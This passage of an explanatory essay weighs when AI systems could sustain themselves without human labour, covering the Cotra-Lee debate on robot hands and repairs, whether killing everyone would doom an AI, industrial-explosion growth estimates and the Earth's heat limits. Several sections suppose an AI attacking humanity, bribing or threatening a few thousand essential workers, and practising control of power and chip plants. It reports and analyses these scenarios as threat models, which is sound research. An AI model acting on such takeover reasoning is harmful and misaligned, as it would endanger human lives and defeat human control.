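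An AI that still needed people to run the grid could not gain the payoff of 5,000 from attacking, so its incentive to attack would begin at roughly the stage Cotra calls adequacy, when machines could just manage without people. By the later stage of supremacy, people would have no labour worth buying. The case for trade is strongest between those two stages. If machines passed through them quickly, rights might only postpone the attack.

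AIs could use the delay to buy what they need to win. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and deny them the right to copy themselves freely. Courts could fine an AI for breaking these rules only if it had savings. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, so that even a victory would harm the AIs. These proposals assume that people would still control the courts and could detect violations.

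Supporters of this view cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea that trade encourages peace, but self-sufficient machines could manufacture replacements for human workers, which none of these communities could do for one another.

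*From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that the model has only one united humanity and one AI, each with two choices. With many AIs, one might attack while the rest were content to trade. The AIs that profited from trade would have a reason to defend people, but only if they expected to gain more from trading than from joining the attack and taking a share of what people owned.

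## How many people the machines still need

Trade can protect people only while they have something useful to the machines, which for most people is their work. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in January 2026 that it might exist within five. In a later debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of it existing within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

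They differ less about intelligence. Lee had said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts that by then anyone will have built enough good robots, worked out how to maintain them and taught them everything that workers know.

### Hands, repairs and the last one per cent

The humanoid robots on sale today can walk, see and pick things up, but Lee thinks their hands are far less capable than human hands, which have many touch sensors and make very fine movements. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking up something fragile is harder because it requires exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's touch. Others answer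 that robots could make do with different sensors, as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to cameras that see less well than eyes.

Cotra suspects that software holds robots back more than hands do. If she is right, a better model could make existing robots useful almost immediately. Lee himself thinks poor hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

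Lee worries more about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. His example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. After seeing them at George Mason University six years ago, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great advance in hardware. Lee blames some mixture of engineering, maintenance and low profits. Even after someone builds a prototype humanoid that can do what a person can, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

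Making AI chips is a much better business than delivering lunches, though. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. The industry has few regulators and likes new technology, and AI companies could buy or build any part of the supply chain that was slow to automate. This argument is convincing for data centres and chip plants, but less so for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where, as Collier pointed out, there may be less to gain from automating any one job.

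Lee expects companies to leave the parts of each job that are hard to automate to people. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do 90 per cent of a task, and hiring someone to set a box of parts beside it costs less than building a robot that can fetch them. If AI systems depended on the work of, say, 50 million people and machines took over 99 per cent of it, the rest would still fill 500,000 jobs. Machines would have to do 99.99 per cent to bring the number down to 5,000. Lee recalls that the self-driving taxi company Waymo could handle about 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take.

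The real number of people would be higher than this sum, which is based on one worker being able to finish the work of a hundred machines wherever they are. That may be possible inside one building, but not when the machines are as far apart as a mine in Chile and a telephone pole in Norway.

Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remaining tasks that still need people. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised software. Language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from very broad training. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. If it does, robots could take over the last one per cent of the work in thousands of jobs within a few years, and the number of people needed would stay high for a long time and then drop suddenly.

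### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Much of what the workers in Taiwan know about their machines isn't in any textbook.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before then, because automating skilled work is profitable. She adds that AIs may become such good learners that they can start an unfamiliar job badly and work out how to do it by reading and experimenting.

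Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether automating a chip plant would be profitable. Lee doubts that a plant would run much faster without its staff, because he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and people mainly deal with breakdowns. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable, but suggests that the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America may be limiting construction. That difficulty, however, gives companies a strong reason to capture the expertise in software. In Lee's thought experiment the workers disappear overnight, whereas Cotra's forecast allows companies ten years to learn from them.

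The hardest knowledge to capture would be about rare faults. A fault that occurs twice a year gives an AI very few examples to learn from, and today's systems need many. Cotra's later post in Planned Obsolescence explains why she thinks this problem is temporary. She expects AIs to be able to carry on AI research alone within a couple of years, and to do it better without human researchers about three years after that. She thinks the resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including mining and chip-making, from orders of magnitude less data. Producing AI hardware without people would then mainly require building enough robots and installing the AI in enough places. If research doesn't produce AI that learns so efficiently, Lee's forecast looks much more plausible than hers.

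### Why the last few per cent of closure are hardest

In the NASA lunar-factory study that Freitas and Gilbreath edited, producing the last few per cent of the materials the factory needed took far more raw material than producing the first 90 per cent. Making all the parts is just as difficult, because a machine added to make one missing part may contain others that the factory can't make.

Freitas and Merkle compare filling these gaps to writing a sentence that correctly states how often it uses each letter. Changing "nine" to "ten" to correct one count removes an *n* and an *i* and adds a *t*, which makes other counts wrong. The NASA team's remedy was to check the design repeatedly, asking whether the factory could make every part, make enough of them and make them fast enough.

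The speed of production matters for chips. If AIs ran on 60 million chips that each lasted six years, they would need 10 million new ones a year to maintain that stock. A plant that made one million a year would show that machines could make chips, but the stock would still shrink to 6 million.

Henry Ford came close to closure for cars at his River Rouge plant outside Detroit. His own mines, quarries and mills supplied ore, limestone and timber, and his plantations in Brazil supplied rubber. The plant made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines, with people working at every stage. To copy itself, it would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and railway.

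Microchips are the worst case because they weigh little but take heavy equipment to make. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips it makes. A lunar factory would therefore do better to import its chips, which add little to a rocket's load.

Machines could raise their closure gradually while importing what they still lacked. Metzger, Muscatello and Mueller (2016), of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, modelled a lunar industry that starts with simple equipment able to make only some of its own parts. The industry improves with each generation and reaches full closure after about twenty years, with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment sent from Earth. An AI industry on Earth could grow in the same way, buying from people whatever it couldn't yet make. People would supply a shrinking share of what the industry needed, but it would still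 stop if they withheld that share.

Much smaller machines might avoid the problem. Freitas and Merkle consider a manipulator arm that the engineer K. Eric Drexler designed on paper, with about 50 parts and 4 million atoms. If the arm could place a million atoms a second, it could build its own mass in four seconds. Cotra thinks tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps partly biological, might come before capable humanoid robots. In this scenario, a superintelligence in a data centre would direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had made such machines. Lee agrees that a clever enough AI would probably find some such method, but he thinks it could take decades. He points out that aircraft outdo birds in some ways, but nobody yet knows how to build a bird that can land on a branch. Counting robots would give no warning if machines became self-sufficient this way.

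In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive unaided, from self-repair to finding raw materials, and concludes that mastering them all could take more than a century without human help. He got his difficulty ratings by asking language models, whose answers mostly reflect what people had already written, so the ratings add little to the opinions of the time.

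### Whether killing everyone early would be suicide

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years, and their supply chain is one of the most complicated in the world. Only a few companies work at each stage. Their engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found these companies hard to copy.

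For a rough idea of how long the chips would last, suppose that they fail at a steady rate of a sixth of the remaining stock per year and nobody makes any more. The share still working after *t* years is e^(−*t*/6), which gives

e^(−6/6) ≈ 0.37 after six years, and e^(−20/6) ≈ 0.036 after twenty.

37 per cent of the chips would survive six years, and under 4 per cent would survive twenty. But an AI might manage with very few, because it would have no customers left to serve and could keep most of the chips as spares. If it could run the rebuilding effort on one chip in a hundred, it would have about 28 years (6 × ln 100) before failures reduced the stock to that level.

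Electricity is more urgent, because the grid needs constant attention. Critics of the suicide argument reply that an AI could survive without the grid. In their scenario, everyone has died, and one AI as clever as John von Neumann runs on a chip wired to a solar panel and controls two robots. Each chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI, and each robot they build from old car parts can help build the next. Manufacturers design rooftop panels to last 25 to 30 years. The wiring in many homes shuts the panels down when the grid fails, but a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and cable.

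The critics also argue that today's supply chains are complicated because companies want to make huge numbers of chips cheaply. An AI with no competitors could use simpler methods that would bankrupt a company. The most advanced chip plants project circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which takes some of the most intricate machinery ever built. The AI could instead draw the patterns with an electron beam, which would be far slower but would probably need much simpler equipment.

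One defender of the suicide argument conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully. Another doubter expected robots made from scrap to be less precise and reliable than the robots that built them, which would themselves wear out doing the work. The robot population would grow only if each robot made, on average, more than one working replacement before it broke down. Nobody knows whether salvaged parts would allow this. The thought experiment therefore shows that killing everyone need not be suicide for an extremely capable AI with decent robots, but it would still be an enormous risk.

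AI Impacts stresses that risk. Dexterous robots would not be enough to remove it, since most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade. A cautious AI would want to practise running mines and chip plants before depending on them, and people would notice this much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. The AI could instead persuade or enslave skilled people, but it would need the cooperation of a great many of them all over the world.

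A reader commented under the post that the argument exaggerates the obstacles because it leaves out how an AI that wanted to overcome them would try to do so. For example, the AI might not have to practise in secret. If Cotra is right, companies will pay AIs to run chip plants and power stations as soon as they can, and an AI could get all the practice it needed while satisfying its customers.

AI Impacts also acknowledges that an AI might not care whether it survived. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources, and so less reason to kill everyone. But some people commit murder and then suicide, and an AI might do something similar even if it needed people to survive.

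### When a few thousand people would be enough

Cotra considers full self-sufficiency a fairly late milestone and thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. A weaker milestone would be a population of AIs that needed only a thousand unskilled people. These workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI with all the knowledge would tell them what to do with their hands.

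Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them at a competitive cost. He thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work, with a few thousand people doing the jobs the robots couldn't. Lee doesn't think so few people would be enough, because those jobs would be scattered across the world.

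The number of people machines still need determines how an AI could take over. To keep tens of millions of people working, an AI would have to win over or coerce whole industries in many countries. If it needed only a few thousand, it could bribe or threaten them, or find enough people who were on its side. Cotra therefore thinks it makes a great difference whether machines need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000.

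A need for a few thousand people would also not protect everyone else. If an AI depended on 5,000 workers, it would have a practical reason to keep about one person in 1.6 million alive, and almost everyone could die without humanity going extinct.

Skill affects people's bargaining power as much as numbers do. If only a thousand engineers knew how to run a chip plant, they could demand a lot, because an AI couldn't replace them within a week. They would have very little leverage if they were just following instructions through earpieces, since almost anyone could do that job. Yamakawa suggests that people might delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their leverage, but warns that this could antagonise any AI that intended to survive.

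### What robots can do now

The best recent evidence of robots working in a real factory comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model released in November 2026 that turns images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable model of this kind. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line required and put them in the right containers. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

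The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or how fast the line ran. If the 96 per cent refers to single brackets, a robot that handled 1,000 in a shift would get 40 wrong. Unless the robot noticed its own mistakes, a person would have to correct them, and Lee expects factories to keep such a person.

Fine work with the fingers is harder. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own results for the previous model. Using a many-fingered hand, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but installed one in only 36 per cent. It succeeded in tying a rubbish bag in 44 per cent of attempts and in using a dustpan in 32 per cent. A scavenging robot would presumably be better at stripping old machines than at assembling new ones.

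In tests on more than 200 tasks, such as tying bows and measuring out liquids, the new model improved on its baseline by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the type of task. If the largest of those gains applied to the light bulb, the robot would fit it successfully 72 per cent of the time, which would be very fast progress but still too unreliable for an electrician's job.

General-purpose language models can also operate robots. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put several in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, and let them practise before testing them on ten household and industrial tasks. Motors don't wear out in a simulation, so this test measures control but not the breakdowns that worry Lee.

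How well a language model operates a robot depends heavily on what it has to control. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves. They could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to handle the movements, and newer models were much better at changing their approach when something went wrong. A language model may therefore be able to direct a repair long before it can carry out the movements itself. The arrangement with human workers and earpieces would work the same way, with the model giving directions and the workers doing the repair.

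These results come from short tasks chosen in advance, so they show little about whether a robot could work for a month without a breakdown, reach a fault in a cramped tunnel or repair another robot. Putting a bracket in a known container also doesn't test the unwritten know-how that an engineer in a chip plant may need to find out why a machine has started ruining wafers.

### What would settle the dispute

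Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see a graph of how good robot hands are, and to know whether someone with $100 million could build a really good one. That would show whether poor hands are a matter of cost or whether, as Lee thinks, the technology is missing. Lee would look at how many humanoids companies make, how capable they are, and especially what they cost and how easily people can repair them.

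Cotra would count a boom in specialised robots as progress towards self-sufficiency, whatever the robots looked like. But Lee would expect each new machine to need a human to carry its parts and fix it, so the number of people needed might not fall much. He would change his mind if companies began directly replacing a growing share of workers with humanoids.

Cotra most wants to know how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. To find out, researchers would have to record what people and machines each do at every step of the supply chain, from mines to power stations. They could then repeat the survey every year. Nobody has done such a survey, so her figure for today is a guess.

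The point at which machines could just manage without people would be easy to miss. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that no one would bother to hand work over to AIs that could barely do it, so nobody would see whether they could. Someone would have to test it deliberately. For example, a company could send the staff of one power station home for a month, keep a repair crew outside the gate, and record every fault that required the crew.

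## How fast robots could multiply and how soon they would crowd the Earth

A self-sustaining machine population would not necessarily crowd people. How soon it might do so depends on how long the population takes to double and how many doublings the Earth can absorb. If it doubled every thirty years, people would have generations to adjust. Several researchers expect much faster growth through an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical production compounds.

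### An economy that builds its own workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that AGI exists and that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, but he assumes no other new technology. Lee, who has doubts about hands and repairs, would not accept that such an AI could operate a robot. If a robot cost $30,000 and did the work of someone paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

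Today, a company that builds a second factory has to find people to staff it, because it can't manufacture workers. This leaves little point in building many more factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put far more of its output into growth.

Suppose an economy makes only one good, a general-purpose machine, and starts with $100 worth of them. Over a year, these machines produce another $100 worth. Materials and wear use up $30 of that, and the remaining $70 joins the stock. The stock then grows by 70 per cent a year and doubles after

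ln 2 / ln 1.7 ≈ 1.3 years.

If people took half of the $70 for their own use, the stock would grow by 35 per cent a year and double in 2.3 years. If they took $67, growth would fall to 3 per cent and doubling would take 23 years, which is closer to how people in rich countries live now.

A real economy makes thousands of goods, and a shortage of one can delay production of the rest. Binder accounts for this with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile the tables, and the latest detailed set, for 2017, covers 402 industries. Other tables list each industry's equipment and buildings.

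Von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Let *x* be a list of what each industry produces in a year. For each dollar of output, let *A* record the materials an industry uses up, *D* the equipment it wears out and *K* the equipment it has to own. If nobody consumes anything and all industries grow at the same rate *g*, then

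*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Output has to cover materials, replacements and new equipment. Only one mix of industries gives the highest possible *g*. With too many steel mills and too few machine-tool makers, steel would pile up while new factories lacked tools. In the one-good economy, *A* and *D* add up to 0.3 and *K* is 1, so *g* is 0.7. The doubling time is then ln 2 / 0.7, or about 1.0 year instead of 1.3, because in the equation each new machine starts work at once rather than at the end of the year.

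With the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The doubling time is still well under two years after accounting for the time it takes to build factories, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. He counts physical goods instead of GDP because prices would change radically once machines made everything.

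His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), shows how much the doubling time depends on the assumptions. If factories work day and night but stop for maintenance, output doubles in about 11 months. The doubling time rises to 18 months if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, or if buildings start producing two years later, on average, and equipment six months later. Milder delays combined with more expensive mining and energy give 1.2 years (about 14 months). All of these are far shorter than today's doubling time of two or three decades.

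In 1945 Leontief used his method to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But Binder applies it to an economy unlike any that has existed, in which machinery would grow from about 1 per cent of output to 17, and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20. Nobody has tested the tables on such a large change. An industry average can also hide a part that only one company makes.

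The tables may also understate growth, because they describe methods that companies chose when workers were expensive. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices and other things only human staff need, replaces durable machines with cheap short-lived ones, and lets industries return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. A steel mill from 1947, for example, employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. He estimates that output could double every four to eight months with these changes.

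### Why the first doubling would be slow

The American economy has many shops, hospitals and houses but few plants that make the machine tools this kind of growth requires, so even with full automation it would spend the first years changing what it produces. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in another two. Doubling electricity generation is harder than doubling the output of machine tools because power stations take a lot of equipment to build and electricity is already a large industry.

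During those years, factory owners would compete for machinery and builders, and the prices of physical goods would probably rise. Binder thinks factories might even hire more people while the boom lasted. Early in an industrial explosion, workers could therefore have better jobs but pay more for goods such as washing machines.

The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines investors diverting part of national output each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13 per cent, about what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. The delay is only about seven years because the automated sector doubles every year, and seven doublings multiply it by 128, which nearly makes up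 for an investment 130 times smaller.

### From directed workers to tiny machines

In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe the same process in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in Cotra's arrangement with cameras and earpieces. Workers and firms would come closer to the productivity of today's best, and many office workers would move to manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold before people were working as efficiently as they can.

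In the second stage, robots replace the workers and begin to build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year. American factories produce about half the value of their own equipment and buildings each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, but Davidson and Hadshar shorten it because AI would manage the factories better. They reach a similar estimate from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but nobody can build the necessary factories that fast, so they again settle on about a year. In their appendix, they give a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

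Their agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because Binder gave them the idea of comparing factories with factory output, and Davidson commented on Binder's work. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, with people building them.

The doubling time would then shrink as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. From the experience of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on, so that even an endless series of doublings would be over in

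3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years.

Nothing physical can double forever, so this series must reach a limit. In the third stage, machines would be very small, because small things can copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the fastest possible doubling time on animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. But animals don't have to manufacture tools such as lathes to reproduce, so it remains unclear whether an industry could double as quickly.

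In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates the limit from energy instead, since solar power can multiply only as fast as each panel collects the energy needed to make another. He designs a panel that resembles the plastic film farmers roll over fields, built to last one year instead of twenty-five. Counting the cables, the batteries and the factories that make them, he calculates that such a power system could double in ten days to a month. He adds that robots and chips have longer supply chains and might take longer to double.

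### What robot makers could deliver by 2030

Robot factories are still far from producing enough machines to crowd the Earth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Companies also made about 570,000 robotic arms, an established product whose output takes eight years to double, and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

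Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that funding is unlimited. They ask how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030.

| | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Possible if more goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanoids** | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million a year | 5–10 million a year |
| **Four-legged robots** | 81,000 | 2–5 million a year | 8–15 million a year |
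| **Drones** | 16 million | 100–200 million a year | 300–500 million a year |

Drone numbers can grow soonest because workshops can assemble drones without a dedicated factory, as they did in Ukraine. Humanoids need factories, which take at best six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, though one year's output could replace tens of millions of workers.

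Gears are the tightest limit on humanoids. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, so each major joint needs a precise set of gears, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. The robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

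even if nobody else bought any. Better hands would make this worse. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other manufacturers copied that design, demand for reducers per robot could triple or more. The dexterity that Lee thinks robots lack would thus mean fewer robots, at least for a while. But gears don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise their production ten to thirty times.

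Going from 16,000 humanoids to between 1.5 and 3 million in five years means doubling output every eight or nine months. That is faster than Binder's whole economy grows, even though these numbers look far more modest than his. A new industry can grow this fast because it can take staff, metal and motors from older industries, whereas an entire economy has no outside source for them.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything, and they leave out robots that build robots. Their figures are a good guide to the first few years after a breakthrough, when there are too few robots to make much difference to production. Binder's model begins with full automation and passes 20 million robots about four years later. He considers that broadly consistent with their estimates, allowing for the time it takes to open the first factories.

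The mines, smelters, power stations and data centres needed to build and run robots would crowd people, but the robots themselves would take up little room. If each one used a kilowatt, 10 million would use a two-thousandth of the energy people use today.

### What could slow the growth

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone machines had replaced could move to the remaining tasks, so production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. He expects that someone would have automated the rest by then. His argument assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, for example that a former accountant can learn to repair a lithography machine.

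The historical evidence supports the worry more strongly than Binder does. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with their existing kinds of machine still improving. Better machines help only a little when the tasks between them stay as slow as before. Binder's own calculation implies that growth of this kind would stop after between four and five doublings if the last twentieth of the work proved impossible to automate.

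Companies may also adopt the technology slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but expect the pace of change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on how quickly AI improves. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), counts as "normal" even electricity and the internet, both of which changed almost everything, but over decades.

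Binder thinks slow adoption would merely delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also points out that few sectors drive growth, so machines could keep doubling even if no hospital or law firm ever used one. This is a good answer to the argument that industrial growth will be slow because doctors are cautious. It is less convincing about power stations and mines, where accidents kill people and permits take years. A delay of twenty years would also matter to the people who would have to live beside the machines, since they could use it to change the law.

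A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. Another reader compared this growth to a video game in which the player lands on an alien planet and builds ever larger automated factories, whether or not the local animals want the products. The first reader had specified that people stay in control, and the second answered that rival states or firms could still expand without limit in an arms race. Growth beyond what people want to consume therefore requires either that kind of competition or machines that no longer work for people.

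Chips could be a bottleneck that the tables don't show. One commenter on the series thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so companies could spend more on them. But spending more doesn't necessarily help when only one firm knows how to make a machine. Binder admitted that he had not investigated the question in detail, and that the problem might be hidden within a broader industry.

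Minerals look less restrictive. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so it could become several times more expensive without slowing the economy much. Copper is among the harder cases. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment means mining about as much again. Ore now contains about 0.5 per cent copper. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would mine ore containing 0.15 per cent, and would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below 0.1 per cent, the copper is bound in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper they use with aluminium, which makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust.

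New mines take years to open, but planners could start early. If a mine took three years to open and the economy doubled every year, they would have to start building eight times the capacity they currently needed. Oil is scarcer, and Binder expects the cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would wreck the climate. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

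Governments could ban the robots. Binder doubts that they would, because the profits would be enormous and an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would open in a neighboring state, and if the United States banned them, China might not. Even if both did, they would have to stop every other country. But the early stages would depend on the few countries that make the advanced chips and most of the precision gears, and those countries could restrict exports before others learned to make them. Governments would have the most control in the slow first years, but they would be least willing to use it then because the boom would be creating jobs.

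A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism, because the tables show that equipment could reproduce quickly if it needed no workers, while the objections about adoption, customers and law concern whether people would allow this.

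### How much heat the Earth can take

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. A smelter, a computer and a robot's motor all warm their surroundings, and the Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. Sunlight supplies vastly more. NASA satellites measure about 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, and the Earth reflects about 30 per cent of it. With a radius of 6.37 million metres, the planet absorbs

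0.7 × 1,361 × π × (6.37 × 10⁶)² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts,

or about 120,000 terawatts. Human energy use is one part in 6,000 of that, which is why its heat has so far made little difference to the global climate.

But after six doublings, energy use would reach 20 × 2⁶ = 1,280 terawatts, about 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Spread over the planet's surface, that is 2.5 watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated in 2021 that the carbon dioxide people had added since 1750 had a warming effect of about 2.2 watts per square metre. On the IPCC's central estimate of how strongly the climate responds, the heat from this energy use would eventually warm the world by about 2 °C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

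The heat would also be uneven. If industry released those 1,280 terawatts over a tenth of the world's land, each square metre there would receive about 86 watts, compared with the roughly 200 watts that very sunny places get from the Sun, averaged over day and night. Winds would carry some of the heat away, but people living among the factories would suffer long before the global average became dangerous.

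After between twelve and thirteen doublings, industry would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature at which the Earth radiates, now about 255 kelvin, would have to rise by

255 × (2^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 48 °C,

and the surface would probably warm by more, since hotter air holds more water vapour. No improvement in engineering can get around this as long as the energy is new to the planet and stays on it. More efficient machines could make more goods with each joule, however, so output could double more often than energy use does.

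Energy Central estimates that at the present rate of growth, energy use would exceed the total sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years. Binder's figures imply a much earlier date. The table is based on his slow start, in which the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, and each one after that takes a year. It assumes that the whole world grows this way and that energy use rises in step with output. The last column shows how much land solar panels would cover if they supplied all the energy, at the 40 watts per square metre that Binder's design would deliver in a sunny place.

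| Doublings | Years after full automation | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Share of all land, if solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 160 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 10 | 1,280 | 1% | 21% |
| 8 | 12 | 5,120 | 4% | 86% |
| 12.5 | 16–17 | about 120,000 | 100% | impossible |

If each doubling took two years after the slow start, the sixth doubling would come after 14 years instead of 10, and the heat would match absorbed sunlight after about 27. If the United States alone grew like this, it would start with about a sixth of the world's energy use and need two or three more doublings to reach each row. MIRI's warning that machines could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months requires much faster growth. Even with a doubling every two weeks, twelve and a half doublings would take about six months, so the warning depends on something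 like Davidson and Hadshar's third stage.

### Solar panels and land

The heat column applies to nuclear power, fusion and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Coal and gas would do their damage earlier, because the carbon dioxide they emit traps far more heat over the years than burning them releases. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Sunlight that would have heated a field becomes electricity, runs a machine and turns into heat somewhere else.

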